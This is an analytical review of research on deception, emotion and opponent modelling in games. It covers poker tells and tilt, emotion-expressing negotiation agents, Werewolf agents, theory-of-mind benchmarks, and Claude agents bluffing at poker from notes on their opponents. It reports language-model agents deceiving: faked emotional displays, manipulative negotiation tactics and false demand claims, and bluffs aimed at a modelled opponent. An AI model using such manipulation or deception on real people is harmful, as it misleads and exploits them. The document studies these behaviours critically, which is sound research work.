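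According to Pursuit's *Beat Their Poker Face*, viewers' ratings correlated at +0.07 with the real strength of the hands when the viewers saw only arms, and at −0.07 when they saw only faces. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one percent of the variation, and with only 20 clips, a different sample of players might have produced a different result. The result for faces was only marginally worse than chance, so it is weak evidence that professionals mislead people with their expressions. Viewers who saw the arms and the face together did no better than chance, which matters for real games because an opponent sees both and has to know which to ignore.

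In another experiment, volunteers rated how confident the players looked and, separately, how smoothly they moved their arms. Both ratings were higher when the players had better cards. Slepian had expected this because earlier research had found that anxiety makes movement less smooth.

A player could use this tell without thinking about emotion, by learning that smooth bets tend to come with strong cards. But if an opponent's hands shook because he had drunk too much coffee, a player relying on that correlation would take him for a bluffer. A player who was trying to work out how he felt could allow for the coffee. Slepian's viewers watched strangers for less than two seconds, so they had no chance to make such a correction.

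### Small edges and faked signs

Even a weak tell can be worth money. In the small betting game described earlier, the equilibrium bettor bluffs with one bet in three, and an opponent who calls breaks even. Suppose the bettor's hand trembles on 55% of bluffs and 48% of strong bets, a correlation of about 0.07 between trembling and bluffing. An opponent who calls only after a tremble wins 2 chips from a bluff on 18.3% of all bets and loses 1 chip to a strong hand on 32%. He gains 2 × 0.183 − 0.32, or about 0.047 chips per bet, which is 0.035 chips per hand because the bettor bets three hands in four. For comparison, knowing that an opponent calls only 30% of bets was worth 0.10 chips per hand to the bettor.

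A profit this small would be hard to distinguish from luck for a long time. On these numbers, the opponent would have to face about 480 bets before his expected profit equalled one standard deviation of his results, and about 1,900 before it equalled two. Simulations in *Beyond Chance*, a study of real-money online hold'em, suggested that skill in general outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands. A regular player can reach such totals, so the defenders of tells are right that a weak signal can be profitable in the long run. But two people who meet once at a tournament will not play nearly enough hands against each other.

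The more serious objection is that people can fake the signs. Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma* that people know their expressions influence others and may control them strategically when they compete. Suppose the bettor can tremble at will. If he trembles with every winning hand and bets every losing hand with a steady arm, his opponent calls the winning hands and folds to the losing ones. He now averages 1.5 chips per hand, twice what he earns at equilibrium.

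The opponent who trusted the tremble therefore loses 0.75 chips per hand to a faker, over 20 times what he gains from an honest trembler. If more than about one bettor in 22 faked the sign and he never noticed, he would do better to ignore it. A sign is safest to use when players don't know they give it. That may have been true of arm movements in 2009, but it is less likely now that newspapers have advised poker players to watch them.

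The poker programs that beat professionals did so without this edge.

### Playing somebody who has just lost

Reading emotion can also help a player who sees only the betting, because of what players call tilt. *Tilt in Online Poker* (Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues, 2020) describes tilt as an episode in which players can no longer control their game by rational decisions. Most players have experienced it. According to *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion*, the word comes from pinball, where a frustrated player who shook the machine saw "tilt" light up and lost the game.

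A player may tilt after a bad hand or losing a large bet he was likely to win. *Sleep or Play Online Poker* also lists tiredness, stress, alcohol and intimidation by other players among the causes. A tilting player tends to become more aggressive, take more risks and find it hard to stop. Experienced players often try to prevent this by leaving the table to cool down, though the evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from tilt.

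Knowing when a player is tilted helps an opponent decide when to change strategy. Suppose a player in the small game calls 40% of bets when calm and 80% when tilted, and is tilted in one hand out of ten. He calls 44% of bets overall, so a bettor who knows only this average will bluff with every losing hand and earn 0.78 chips per hand. A bettor who stops bluffing whenever the player is tilted earns 0.81. The second bettor could do this without any concept of anger, by keeping separate counts for the hands that follow a big loss.

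Separate counts would work less well, however, when two people react differently to the same loss. If one shrugs and the other swears at the dealer, a bettor who notices can adjust at once, while a bettor who only counts needs many more hands to tell them apart. Recognising the emotion would therefore save time, much as a model of beliefs can save a player from learning every situation separately.

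It is hard to say how much time or money reading an opponent's emotions would save. Moreau and colleagues were concerned that tilt might lead people into gambling problems, so they examined the links between tilt, anxiety, depression and excessive gambling in 291 online players. A program designed to profit from tilt would need different facts, such as how much more often a player calls in the 20 hands after a large loss. An equilibrium program already profits from any tilted bets that lose money against sound play.

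### Showing an emotion and causing one

Showing an opponent an emotion may change only what he thinks, whereas intimidating him into tilting changes what he feels. The best-known experiments on games and expressed emotion mostly concern the effects of showing an emotion.

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 people play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer character called Ethan. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more points whatever the other player does, but both players score less if both defect than if both cooperate. Ethan defected in the first round, then copied the participant's previous move in each later round.

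Ethan's face followed one of two rules. Under the first, he smiled when both players had cooperated and showed regret when he had defected against a participant who cooperated. Under the second, he showed regret at mutual cooperation and joy at exploiting the participant. People cooperated in 44.6% of rounds under the first rule and 23.8% under the second.

The difference was statistically significant, but with 40 people the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percentage points. Copying may also have enlarged the gap, because a participant who took the smile as encouragement and cooperated would get cooperation in return, and so have another reason to keep cooperating.

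The same smile had opposite effects in the two conditions, so people were not just responding to a friendly face. De Melo and colleagues explain the result with appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how an event bears on a person's goals. Someone who knows the event and the goals can work out the emotion. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can also infer the goals, which de Melo and colleagues call reverse appraisal. For example, if a player smiles after exploiting you, you can infer that they probably wanted to exploit you.

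One experiment tested whether facial expressions work by changing what people believe about the other player's view of the situation. Participants imagined playing a round and then saw the other player, Ethan, react either with an expression or with a sentence such as "I like this outcome". For regret, he said that he did not like the outcome and blamed himself for it. The sentences had the same effect as the faces on how much cooperation participants expected. Three more experiments supported the same explanation.

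This is a difficulty for the view that emotion gives a player something that beliefs do not. Ethan's regret worked because it was evidence about his intentions, and a plain sentence worked equally well. The view that deception rests on beliefs can easily accommodate such evidence by treating an expression of emotion as one more signal. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019), a review of this research, also connects it with theory of mind.

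Emotions can still spread directly. People tend to copy each other's expressions and may come to feel something similar, and de Melo and colleagues accept that this can happen alongside the inference. The two are hard to separate, as their account of earlier work on anger shows. People tend to concede to an angry negotiator, and the researchers who found this concluded that people took the anger to mean the negotiator would not accept a low offer, although conceding also looks like an effect of fear.

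Ethan displayed the expression that matched the result of the round, so he did not need to recognise anything in the participant's face. Computers can also recognise expressions in this kind of game. In *Emotional Signaling in a Social Dilemma*, Stratou, Hoegen and colleagues used automatic facial analysis on people who played the prisoner's dilemma face to face, and found that smiles went with a tendency to cooperate. But this finding may not apply to poker, because players in the prisoner's dilemma may want to cooperate, while a poker player has every reason to control his face.

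### What emotional intelligence tests measure

Language models do very well on written tests about emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

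| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone in a short story feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What someone should do about a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | How to handle one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% |
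| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to handle a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two tests cover what somebody feels, and on those the models led by 18 points rather than 25. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the right answer is that Alfonso feels relief. The test's answers come from appraisal theory, so most of its questions require reasoning from a situation to an emotion. De Melo and colleagues think people reverse this reasoning when they look at an opponent. A player usually knows what has just happened and has to infer the opponent's goal.

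The stories also aren't written to mislead the reader. Alfonso isn't hiding his relief, whereas a poker player or a werewolf would be. One of the four parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test measures how well people recognize emotion from nonverbal signs, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use that part.

The test questions are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But memorization is unlikely to explain everything, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests. Across five studies with 467 people in total, participants scored 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals. The models are evidently good at matching emotions to situations. That could help them predict tilt from a written description of a game, but the tests don't show that it would help them win more chips.

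### A buyer that changes its mood

The gain from displaying an emotion is easier to measure in a price negotiation. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a language-model buyer that takes on one of seven moods before each message: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. The program adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt, and the model writes in that mood.

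An evolutionary search decides which mood should follow which.

1. The program creates a population of policies with random sequences of moods.
2. Each policy negotiates with a seller and receives a score.
3. The program keeps the best policies, splices together sequences from others and changes some moods at random.
4. It counts how often each mood follows each other mood and turns the counts into probabilities. If sadness follows anger in 6 cases out of 10, for instance, and the program adds 1 to each of the seven counts to avoid zeros, the estimate is (6 + 1) / (10 + 7), or 0.41.
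5. It blends these probabilities with the old ones and repeats the process.

A successful negotiation scores in proportion to *b* / (1 + log *e*), where *b* is the buyer's saving on a scale from 0 to 1 and *e* is the number of rounds, and a failed one scores zero. A saving of 0.4 is worth 0.153 after five rounds and 0.121 after ten, so the search favours quick deals.

Long and colleagues tested the buyer in 20 scenarios involving goods such as furniture, electronics and vehicles. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which made nine pairings. The evolved buyer saved the most in all nine and almost always reached a deal. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no instructions about mood, but their negotiations broke down more often. GPT-5-mini sellers made concessions to buyers who showed anger or disgust,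 and DeepSeek sellers made them to buyers who showed sadness or fear. Hardly any fixed mood won concessions from Gemini sellers.

The evolved buyer gains from expressing emotion without recognising any in the seller. Its next mood depends on its last one, through the table of probabilities. If the table gives a 41% chance of moving from anger to sadness, that chance is the same whether the seller has just apologised or threatened to walk away. The program keeps updating the table during a negotiation, but it does so from the buyer's own sequence of moods. Only the wording of the buyer's message responds to what the seller wrote.

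It is unclear how much of the gain comes from emotion. Long and colleagues tested the evolved policies against the same sellers they had used to select them, while the buyers those policies beat had not been optimized by any search. A fairer comparison would be with a buyer that evolved something unemotional, such as a sequence of bargaining styles. Savings also rose from 18.1% to 41.5% when the researchers raised a setting that makes the moods change more freely, so variety itself may explain much of the gain.

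Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned through the optimisation to manipulate buyers, for example by threatening to raise the price after five rounds or by making false claims about demand. But only buyers were optimised, and the sellers had no instructions about emotion, so it is more likely that the models already used these tactics when told to sell. Every negotiator was also a language model, so the experiment shows how one model's words affect another's replies. A person might respond differently to a buyer who is furious, then tearful, then cheerful, and just find the behaviour strange.

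### Faces and voices in Werewolf

MultiMind, the Werewolf agent that searches for the least suspicious statement, also classifies emotion in faces and voices when it plays against people. One model assigns each player's tone of voice to one of eight categories, such as happy, angry or afraid, and another does the same for facial expressions. These labels are among the inputs to the network that predicts who suspects whom.

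MultiMind chooses its emotions the same way it chooses its statements, from 64 combinations of eight facial expressions and eight tones. It has no face or voice, so the other players see the emotions as written labels next to its words.

In the 80 games with human volunteers, MultiMind won 42.2% of the games it played, the best of the other agents won 40.6%, and the volunteers won 40.0%. Each game included four agents drawn at random from a set of five, so each agent played about 64 games, and MultiMind's lead over the next-best agent was roughly one win. Even a larger lead would not have shown that reading faces helped, because MultiMind also differed from the other agents in its search and its model of suspicion.

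When Zhang and colleagues removed either the facial or the vocal emotion labels, the network predicted suspicion less accurately, both in games between agents and in recordings of human games. The result from the recordings is modest evidence that real expressions carry some information about whom people suspect, though only 15 human games were available for checking the predictions.

When researchers tested the effect on winning, the win rate fell only slightly and stayed above 60% against every rival. But the players were language models that wrote their own emotion labels, so a werewolf could lie by labelling itself "happy" as easily as it could lie in a sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reading a real face helps MultiMind win. To find out, researchers could have it play against people, with the camera labels switched on in some games and shuffled between players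 in others.

There is even less evidence for Avalon and Diplomacy. The tests of ReCon did not vary whether the model considered other players' feelings, and Cicero does not estimate its partner's mood. Language models may well mention in their private reasoning that another player sounds nervous or defensive, but neither set of experiments measured whether such remarks were accurate or affected who won.

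## Does good play show that a model tracks beliefs?

A language model that wins at Werewolf often gives a sensible explanation for its moves, such as "Ben trusts me, so I can safely accuse Anna". Some researchers treat such wins and explanations as evidence of theory of mind. Others think the model has only learned which moves and sentences tend to go together in such games. Either account would explain the wins, so a higher win rate is not evidence for one over the other.

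Researchers can get better evidence by having the model play against a program that calculates its beliefs, so that they know exactly what the opponent believes. They can then ask the model what the opponent believes or will do next, and score the answer. They can also tell the model what the opponent believes, which should help very little if the model already tracks those beliefs. Giving it a false account of those beliefs should make it play worse if it uses beliefs at all.

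### Stories about false beliefs

The earliest tests of language models used false-belief stories like the one about the chocolate in the cupboard. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reviews the results. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, and another team found that it did at least as well as people on a set of tests that included false beliefs and misdirection. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models' answers significantly worse.

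A small change to the story can make its usual ending inconsistent with what the character believes. Suppose the cupboard has a glass door, so that the returning character can see the chocolate is gone. A reader who keeps track of what she knows will no longer expect her to look there, but a model that has learned how such stories normally end will still answer "the cupboard". Its correct answer to the original story was therefore not evidence that it tracked her belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that models do respond to what a character believes, but less reliably than people do.

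Some questions about second-order beliefs can be answered with first-order reasoning. If Anna and Ben have seen the same events, the answer to "Where does Anna think Ben will look?" is just where Ben will look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) checked how many reasoning steps such questions need. Only 36.2% of 1,998 second-order questions in ToMi, a popular set, needed both steps, as did 6.6% of 3,298 in another set, ExploreToM. A high score on these sets may show little more than first-order reasoning.

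A model can also answer correctly while getting other beliefs in the same story wrong. *OmniToM* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies where Bob thinks the ball is but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. It therefore has models set out all the characters' beliefs, instead of scoring one final answer.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that models can state what a character knows but fail to apply it. Suppose Carla picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, then wrongly predict that she will put the carton back. A deceiver with this weakness could describe its victim's beliefs accurately and still choose a lie that wouldn't work.

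### Better play without better beliefs

Xie and colleagues tested both abilities in repeated hide-and-seek. In each 50-round match, the model won or lost a point per round and saw only the past moves and scores. Its opponents included programs that reason about other players to a known depth, so before every round the researchers could look up the probability that the opponent assigned to the model going left and the probability that the opponent itself would go left.

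Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 9,600 decisions from its own earlier games, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Against an order-two opponent, its average score per match rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Each average came from 20 matches.

Most of this gain could have come from the model becoming harder to predict, which is a simpler explanation than learning to read its opponent. Before training, the model was predictable and its opponent exploited this. Its score of −13.5 means it won 36.5% of rounds, and its score of +2.3 after training means it won 52.3%. A player who tossed a coin before every round would average zero against any opponent, and over 20 matches luck alone would typically move that average by about 1.6 points, so the trained model was not clearly better than a coin-tosser.

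To see whether training had improved the model's beliefs, Xie and colleagues tested a second version, also trained to write down the opponent's strategy and predicted move. It too played better than before in both roles. They showed it six recorded ten-round matches, asked it what the opponent believed, and scored each answer by its squared error. For example, if the opponent thinks the model has a 60% chance of going left and the model reports 70%, the squared error is 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01.

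The trained model's average error was 0.0161, higher than the 0.0105 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. Further training on the beliefs reduced the error only to about 0.015. The model's confidence about the opponent's next move was also worse than a constant guess, although training had improved it. These results show that a model can play better without giving accurate reports about its opponent. They don't prove that the model had no useful idea of its opponent's beliefs, because there were only six matches and the questions differed from those in live play.

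A player in this game doesn't need an accurate probability to choose well. A seeker who thinks there is a 51% chance of finding the hider on the left should go left, and so should one who thinks the chance is 99%. Any training that moves the model's estimate to the correct side of 50% will improve its score, even if the estimate is still inaccurate.

Exploiting an opponent's simple habit can help even more. One opponent in the study repeats a choice that has just won and switches after a loss. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards beat this opponent in about 88% of rounds as the seeker, but won only about 51% of rounds against the order-two opponent and 41% against GPT-5.4. In a league made up mostly of opponents with obvious habits, this model would seem excellent at judging other players.

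### What the written reasoning is worth

People who see theory of mind in such games can cite the model's reasoning as well as its wins, so Xie and colleagues checked whether the steps of that reasoning were consistent. In one format, the model had to write down the opponent's likely next move, its own best move and its final choice. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had called best. But as the seeker, it should have gone where it predicted the hider would go, and it did so in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Tossing a coin would have matched its prediction about 500 times.

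Training can make a model's reasoning consistent without improving its forecasts. After further training with rewards, the steps in the model's reasoning agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, so a reader of its explanations would have found nothing wrong with them. But its forecasts of the opponent's moves still had an average squared error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 from always making the same guess.

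Writing down the steps of reasoning about the opponent had mixed effects on play. Against the order-two opponent, it raised GPT-5.4's score as the hider by 9 points per match, but the gain as the seeker could have been chance. Against the opponent that repeats winning choices, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points per match lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider when it had to write the steps. Its results with and without the written steps came from separate runs with some differences in the prompts, so part of the drop may have another cause.

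### Giving a model the right belief

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to distinguish trouble inferring an opponent's beliefs from trouble using them. In 54 decisions taken from six recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers replaced that estimate with the true value.

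The content of the belief mattered. GPT-5.4's choices were worth about 0.30 points more per round (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39) with the opponent's true beliefs than with beliefs taken from other matches. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can use information about an opponent's belief.

But using it in this game is easy. Suppose the opponent expects GPT-5.4 to go left. A hiding opponent will go right to avoid GPT-5.4, and a seeking opponent will go left to find it. In both cases, GPT-5.4 should go right, so the rule "do the opposite of what the opponent expects" is enough for either role. Xie and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 may have followed such a rule.

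Working out what the opponent believed was the hard part. In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's belief had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. The constant answer is hard to beat here because these opponents were rarely certain. Their beliefs were typically about 11 percentage points away from 50%, while GPT-5.4's reports were typically about 16 points away from the truth. A model could have a larger error than the constant answer even if it always knew which side of 50% the belief was on, because it could exaggerate how far the belief was from 50%.

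GPT-5.4's own estimates were probably often wrong in direction as well as exaggerated. The do-the-opposite rule needs only the direction, so exaggeration alone shouldn't lead to wrong choices. Yet the model chose correctly only two thirds of the time when it relied on its own estimates. This inference assumes that it used them the same way it used the true ones.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules for updating its beliefs, it calculated the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. A predictor that they had trained on similar matches forecast the opponent's moves from the same history with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The history therefore contained useful evidence, although the predictor had been trained on these opponents and GPT-5.4 had not.

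Qwen2.5-7B had a similar weakness. After training to forecast moves, its error was 0.012 when the prompt named the type of opponent and its settings, and 0.052 when the prompt gave only the history. Leaving the opponent's type and settings out of half the training examples reduced the history-only error by about a third. This is only roughly comparable to the GPT-5.4 result, because the models had different training and faced different questions. All of the opponents were programs, and people may be easier or harder to predict.

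### Beliefs described and beliefs inferred

People seem to do better than language models at finding out what somebody thinks. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people and o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, to persuade somebody to change their behaviour. The persuader first had to discover what the other party believed and wanted. People did 11% better than o1-preview, and Moore and colleagues suggest this is because people know they have to ask. When the persuader already knew the other party's preferences, o1-preview did better than people. Like GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek, o1-preview could plan around somebody's thoughts when they were described to it but had trouble working them out.

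Newer models do well when the text states all the facts that determine a belief. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a text game about objects in containers. The model is on a team with a character called B. In one scenario, another character, C, puts a ball in a box. B leaves, and C then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. B must name what is in the box. B still thinks it is the ball, so the model should spend half a point to tell B about the banana and win a full point for the team. If nothing had changed while B was away, the model should stay silent and save the half point.

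In Ackerman's test, a model has to act on what other players believe, and it loses points for speaking unnecessarily. Ackerman first had models choose immediately, without written reasoning. Models older than GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance, while the most recent matched a small group of human players at tracking what the others knew. When models could reason in writing first, even older ones did well, and the best made almost no mistakes.

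Ackerman also tested whether the models were simply reacting to the amount of text. Adding irrelevant events to a story made little consistent difference to the accuracy of models that answered immediately. These models became less accurate when the story included certain added changes in what a character knew, such as an object being moved while B was out and then moved back. We would expect this pattern from a model that updates a record of each character's knowledge, and it is the best evidence in these studies that newer models track beliefs.

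Some lies in the game depended on what the opponent believed. When an opponent was about to answer, a model could give up half a point to lie. The lie is worthwhile if the opponent knows the truth and would otherwise score a point, but it wastes the half point if the opponent is already wrong. Models that reasoned in writing were much better at telling the two cases apart. A simple habit of lying to opponents would not produce that pattern, but a rule based on who was in the room at the last move might.

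Ackerman's results and those of Xie and colleagues are compatible, because the two games require different inferences. Ackerman's stories mention every time a character enters or leaves, so the model can work out what each character knows from what they saw. In hide-and-seek, both players see every move, and the model has to infer what the opponent has concluded from those moves. Social deduction games need both kinds of inference. A werewolf can read in the transcript that Ben heard her accusation, but it is harder for her to tell whether he believed it.

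Progress also varies with the task. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses a cooperative game in which two players must independently choose the same answer, with varying amounts of information about each other's identities. Only the leading models succeeded. Weaker ones often confused what they knew with what their partner knew. A model that made this mistake while playing a werewolf might defend itself against an accusation that no other player had thought of.

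*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* tested language models on Decrypto, a board game in which players give their teammates clues that the other team tries to decode. The models did worse than people and worse than simple programs that only measure how similar words are. In two experiments adapted from child psychology, the latest reasoning models did significantly worse than their predecessors, the reverse of Ackerman's trend. A newer model's success in one game is therefore weak evidence that it will track beliefs in another.

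### A player who wants to be voted out

In ordinary Werewolf, villagers can win by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about anybody's beliefs or goals. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this strategy risky by adding a Jester, who wins by being voted out and therefore tries to look guilty. If he is voted out, the villagers and the werewolves all lose. The prompts warned the other players not to vote for somebody just because they looked suspicious, since that player might be the Jester.

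Mittal ran 60 games with ten players each, using GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024 or 2025. One model played every role in a game. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, and so lost immediately. The rate was 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30% to 40% for Llama-3.3-70B. Each condition had only ten games, but GPT-4.1 behaved the same way in a larger run where the roles were reassigned at random each time.

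Mittal then replaced the Jester with an ordinary villager. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, up from 35% of comparable games with the Jester. A researcher who had seen only the games without the Jester might have concluded that GPT-4.1 understood the other players very well.

Another possible explanation for the votes is that the players who voted for the Jester may have had no way to identify him from the conversation. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guess everyone's role. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the rate expected from picking one of the four roles at random.

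That excuse works for the villagers but less well for the werewolves. They know each other's identities, so a werewolf can tell that a suspicious player who isn't her partner is either the Jester or an innocent villager. In Mittal's figures, Jesters also attracted far more suspicion than villagers did. A werewolf who thought about what each player wanted could have refused to vote for any suspicious non-partner on the first day, even without being sure which one was the Jester.

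Some of the failure may have come from general weakness in the role, since GPT-4.1's werewolves also lost every game that had no Jester. The experiment shows that these models often followed suspicion when they should have considered another player's goal. It doesn't show what they would do with more practice, and newer models may do better.

### A confident belief and a lucky capture

The lack of a link between beliefs and play is even clearer in a chess variant. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had language models play a game in which each side has a secret royal piece, and capturing it wins. The king starts as the royal piece, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly give the role to another piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the royal one.

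Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only 1 of them was. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. These samples are too small to rank the models, except to place Gemini 3.1 Pro above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Flash-Lite could win even when its belief was wrong. On one turn it gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal and gave a third piece no chance. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one. In the game record the capture looks well informed, although Flash-Lite had stated that the royal piece was probably one of the other two.

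The errors were partly due to the difficulty of the task. Joshi found that once the royal role could move between pieces, no method he tried reliably beat giving every enemy piece the same probability, not even a program built to track the royal piece exactly. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be royal than the others. Flash-Lite could hardly have known where the royal piece was, so its main mistake was being so confident. With no information, a player should give each of ten enemy pieces a 10% chance. Another benchmark had already ranked Flash-Lite as the most poorly calibrated of 15 models, so the experiment may reveal more about its confidence in general than about how it models opponents.

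### Looking for beliefs inside the model

All of these tests evaluate a model by its answers and moves. Researchers can also look for beliefs in its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text or images. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations. If a probe can predict whether a character in a story has a true or a false belief, the activations must contain information about whether the belief is true.

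*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied probes to models that process video as well as text. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the activations of some components separated scenes in which a character's belief was true from scenes in which it was false. This shows that the information was present in the activations, but not that the model used it. A probe might instead be detecting a related fact, such as whether the character was absent when an object moved.

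Changing the activations is a stronger test. If the model's answer about a character then changes in the expected way, those activations probably help produce the answer.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses such interventions to study how open models keep beliefs apart from facts. In a typical story, a character believes a cup is blue when it is red, and the model has to answer questions about both the belief and the fact. The paper traces this separation to how the model routes information through a place that beliefs and facts share. It covers several sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two other small models.

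Experiments like these are strong evidence that language models sometimes do more than match the surface of a story, but they do not show that a model uses the same information to choose a lie. The study of beliefs and facts did not test whether models can predict what a character will do, which is the step they struggled with in *SimpleToM*. Such interventions also require access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI does not release these for GPT-5.4, so outside researchers can study how it represents an opponent only through its outputs.

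## Does deception change when opponent modelling is added or removed?

Even without looking inside a game-playing AI, researchers can add or remove its opponent model and see whether its deception changes. If the AI uses that model to deceive, removing it should make the AI lie less or lie to the wrong players, and adding one should have the opposite effect. Silencing Cicero, as in the simulated games described earlier, does not test this, because it removes the messages but leaves the predictions about other players in place. Several recent experiments come closer, but most measured who won and few measured who was deceived.

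### Poker with and without notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, play Texas hold'em against one another in sessions of 100 hands. In some sessions the agents could keep a file of notes between hands, while in others they were told not to create or open any files. In half the sessions of each kind, the agents also received strategy advice, such as how to judge odds and which hands to play. Each of the four combinations was run five times, for 20 sessions in all.

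The agents described one another in their notes. One wrote "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (after the fourth shared card), and then raised in three consecutive betting rounds with a nine and a six until Doyle folded. Lin and Hou distinguished bluffs like this, which an agent makes because its model of the opponent predicts a fold, from simple bluffs, in which an agent raises with a weak hand regardless of the opponent.

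| Condition | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that an agent needs memory to base its deception on an opponent model. Agents without notes still made simple bluffs, which fits the minimal view. They made fewer simple bluffs than agents with notes when both had advice, but slightly more when neither did.

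The two zeros are probably partly due to how opponent modelling was measured. Lin and Hou had Claude Sonnet grade each agent's notes from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (the agent considers what an opponent thinks of it). The agents without memory could not write notes, and a check after the sessions confirmed that they had left none, so they would have scored 0 whatever they had thought about Doyle during a hand.

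Lin and Hou do not explain how they established the reason for each bluff. If they relied on the notes, they could not have identified a bluff based on an opponent model in the other two conditions. They say the agents without notes had equivalent information about the game in their context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Such an agent could have noticed that Doyle kept folding and bluffed him for that reason without recording it. GPT-4o regraded a sample of 127 sets of notes and mostly agreed with Claude, but this check did not cover agents without notes.

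Lin and Hou acknowledge that they also gave the two groups different instructions, inviting one to write and forbidding the other to. They suggest adding a condition in which agents reflect on their opponents but cannot keep the text. They say that the opponent models appeared without prompting, but the agents without strategic advice had instructions to track their opponents.

### What the notes did to the betting

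The bets give evidence that does not depend on reading the agents' notes. Lin and Hou compared the agents' choices before the first shared cards with a cautious chart of starting hands. Agents with notes and advice followed the chart 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. Agents followed the chart less often in every session with notes than in any session without them, so memory very probably changed how they played.

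That does not mean they were exploiting anybody. The chart suits a full table, and Lin and Hou note that good players play many more hands when only three people are at the table. An agent could therefore play better against everyone by departing from the chart.

If the agents were exploiting their opponents, they should have described them accurately. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels, such as "aggressive", against how the opponents had played, and 31 were right (55.4%). Guessing would have got about 28 right. The agents did use stronger words for opponents whose play was further from the average, with a rank correlation of 0.36, so they may have noticed that a player stood out without knowing in which direction. There were also few differences to notice, because all the players were copies of one model.

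After an agent first labelled an opponent, its betting changed about twice as much as the betting of agents without memory did at arbitrary points in a session. But a related significance test gave a *p*-value of 0.26, and the comparison is biased because an agent is likely to write a note just after a striking event, such as losing a large pot. That event could change its play even if it wrote nothing.

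The notes had no clear effect on chip totals either. The gap between the richest and poorest player averaged 45,246 chips with notes and advice and 22,535 with advice alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The larger figure is also puzzling, because three players who start with 10,000 chips each have only 30,000 between them, and the paper mentions no way to buy more. All three players in a session had the same access to notes, so even a reliable gap would show only that someone at the table lost heavily.

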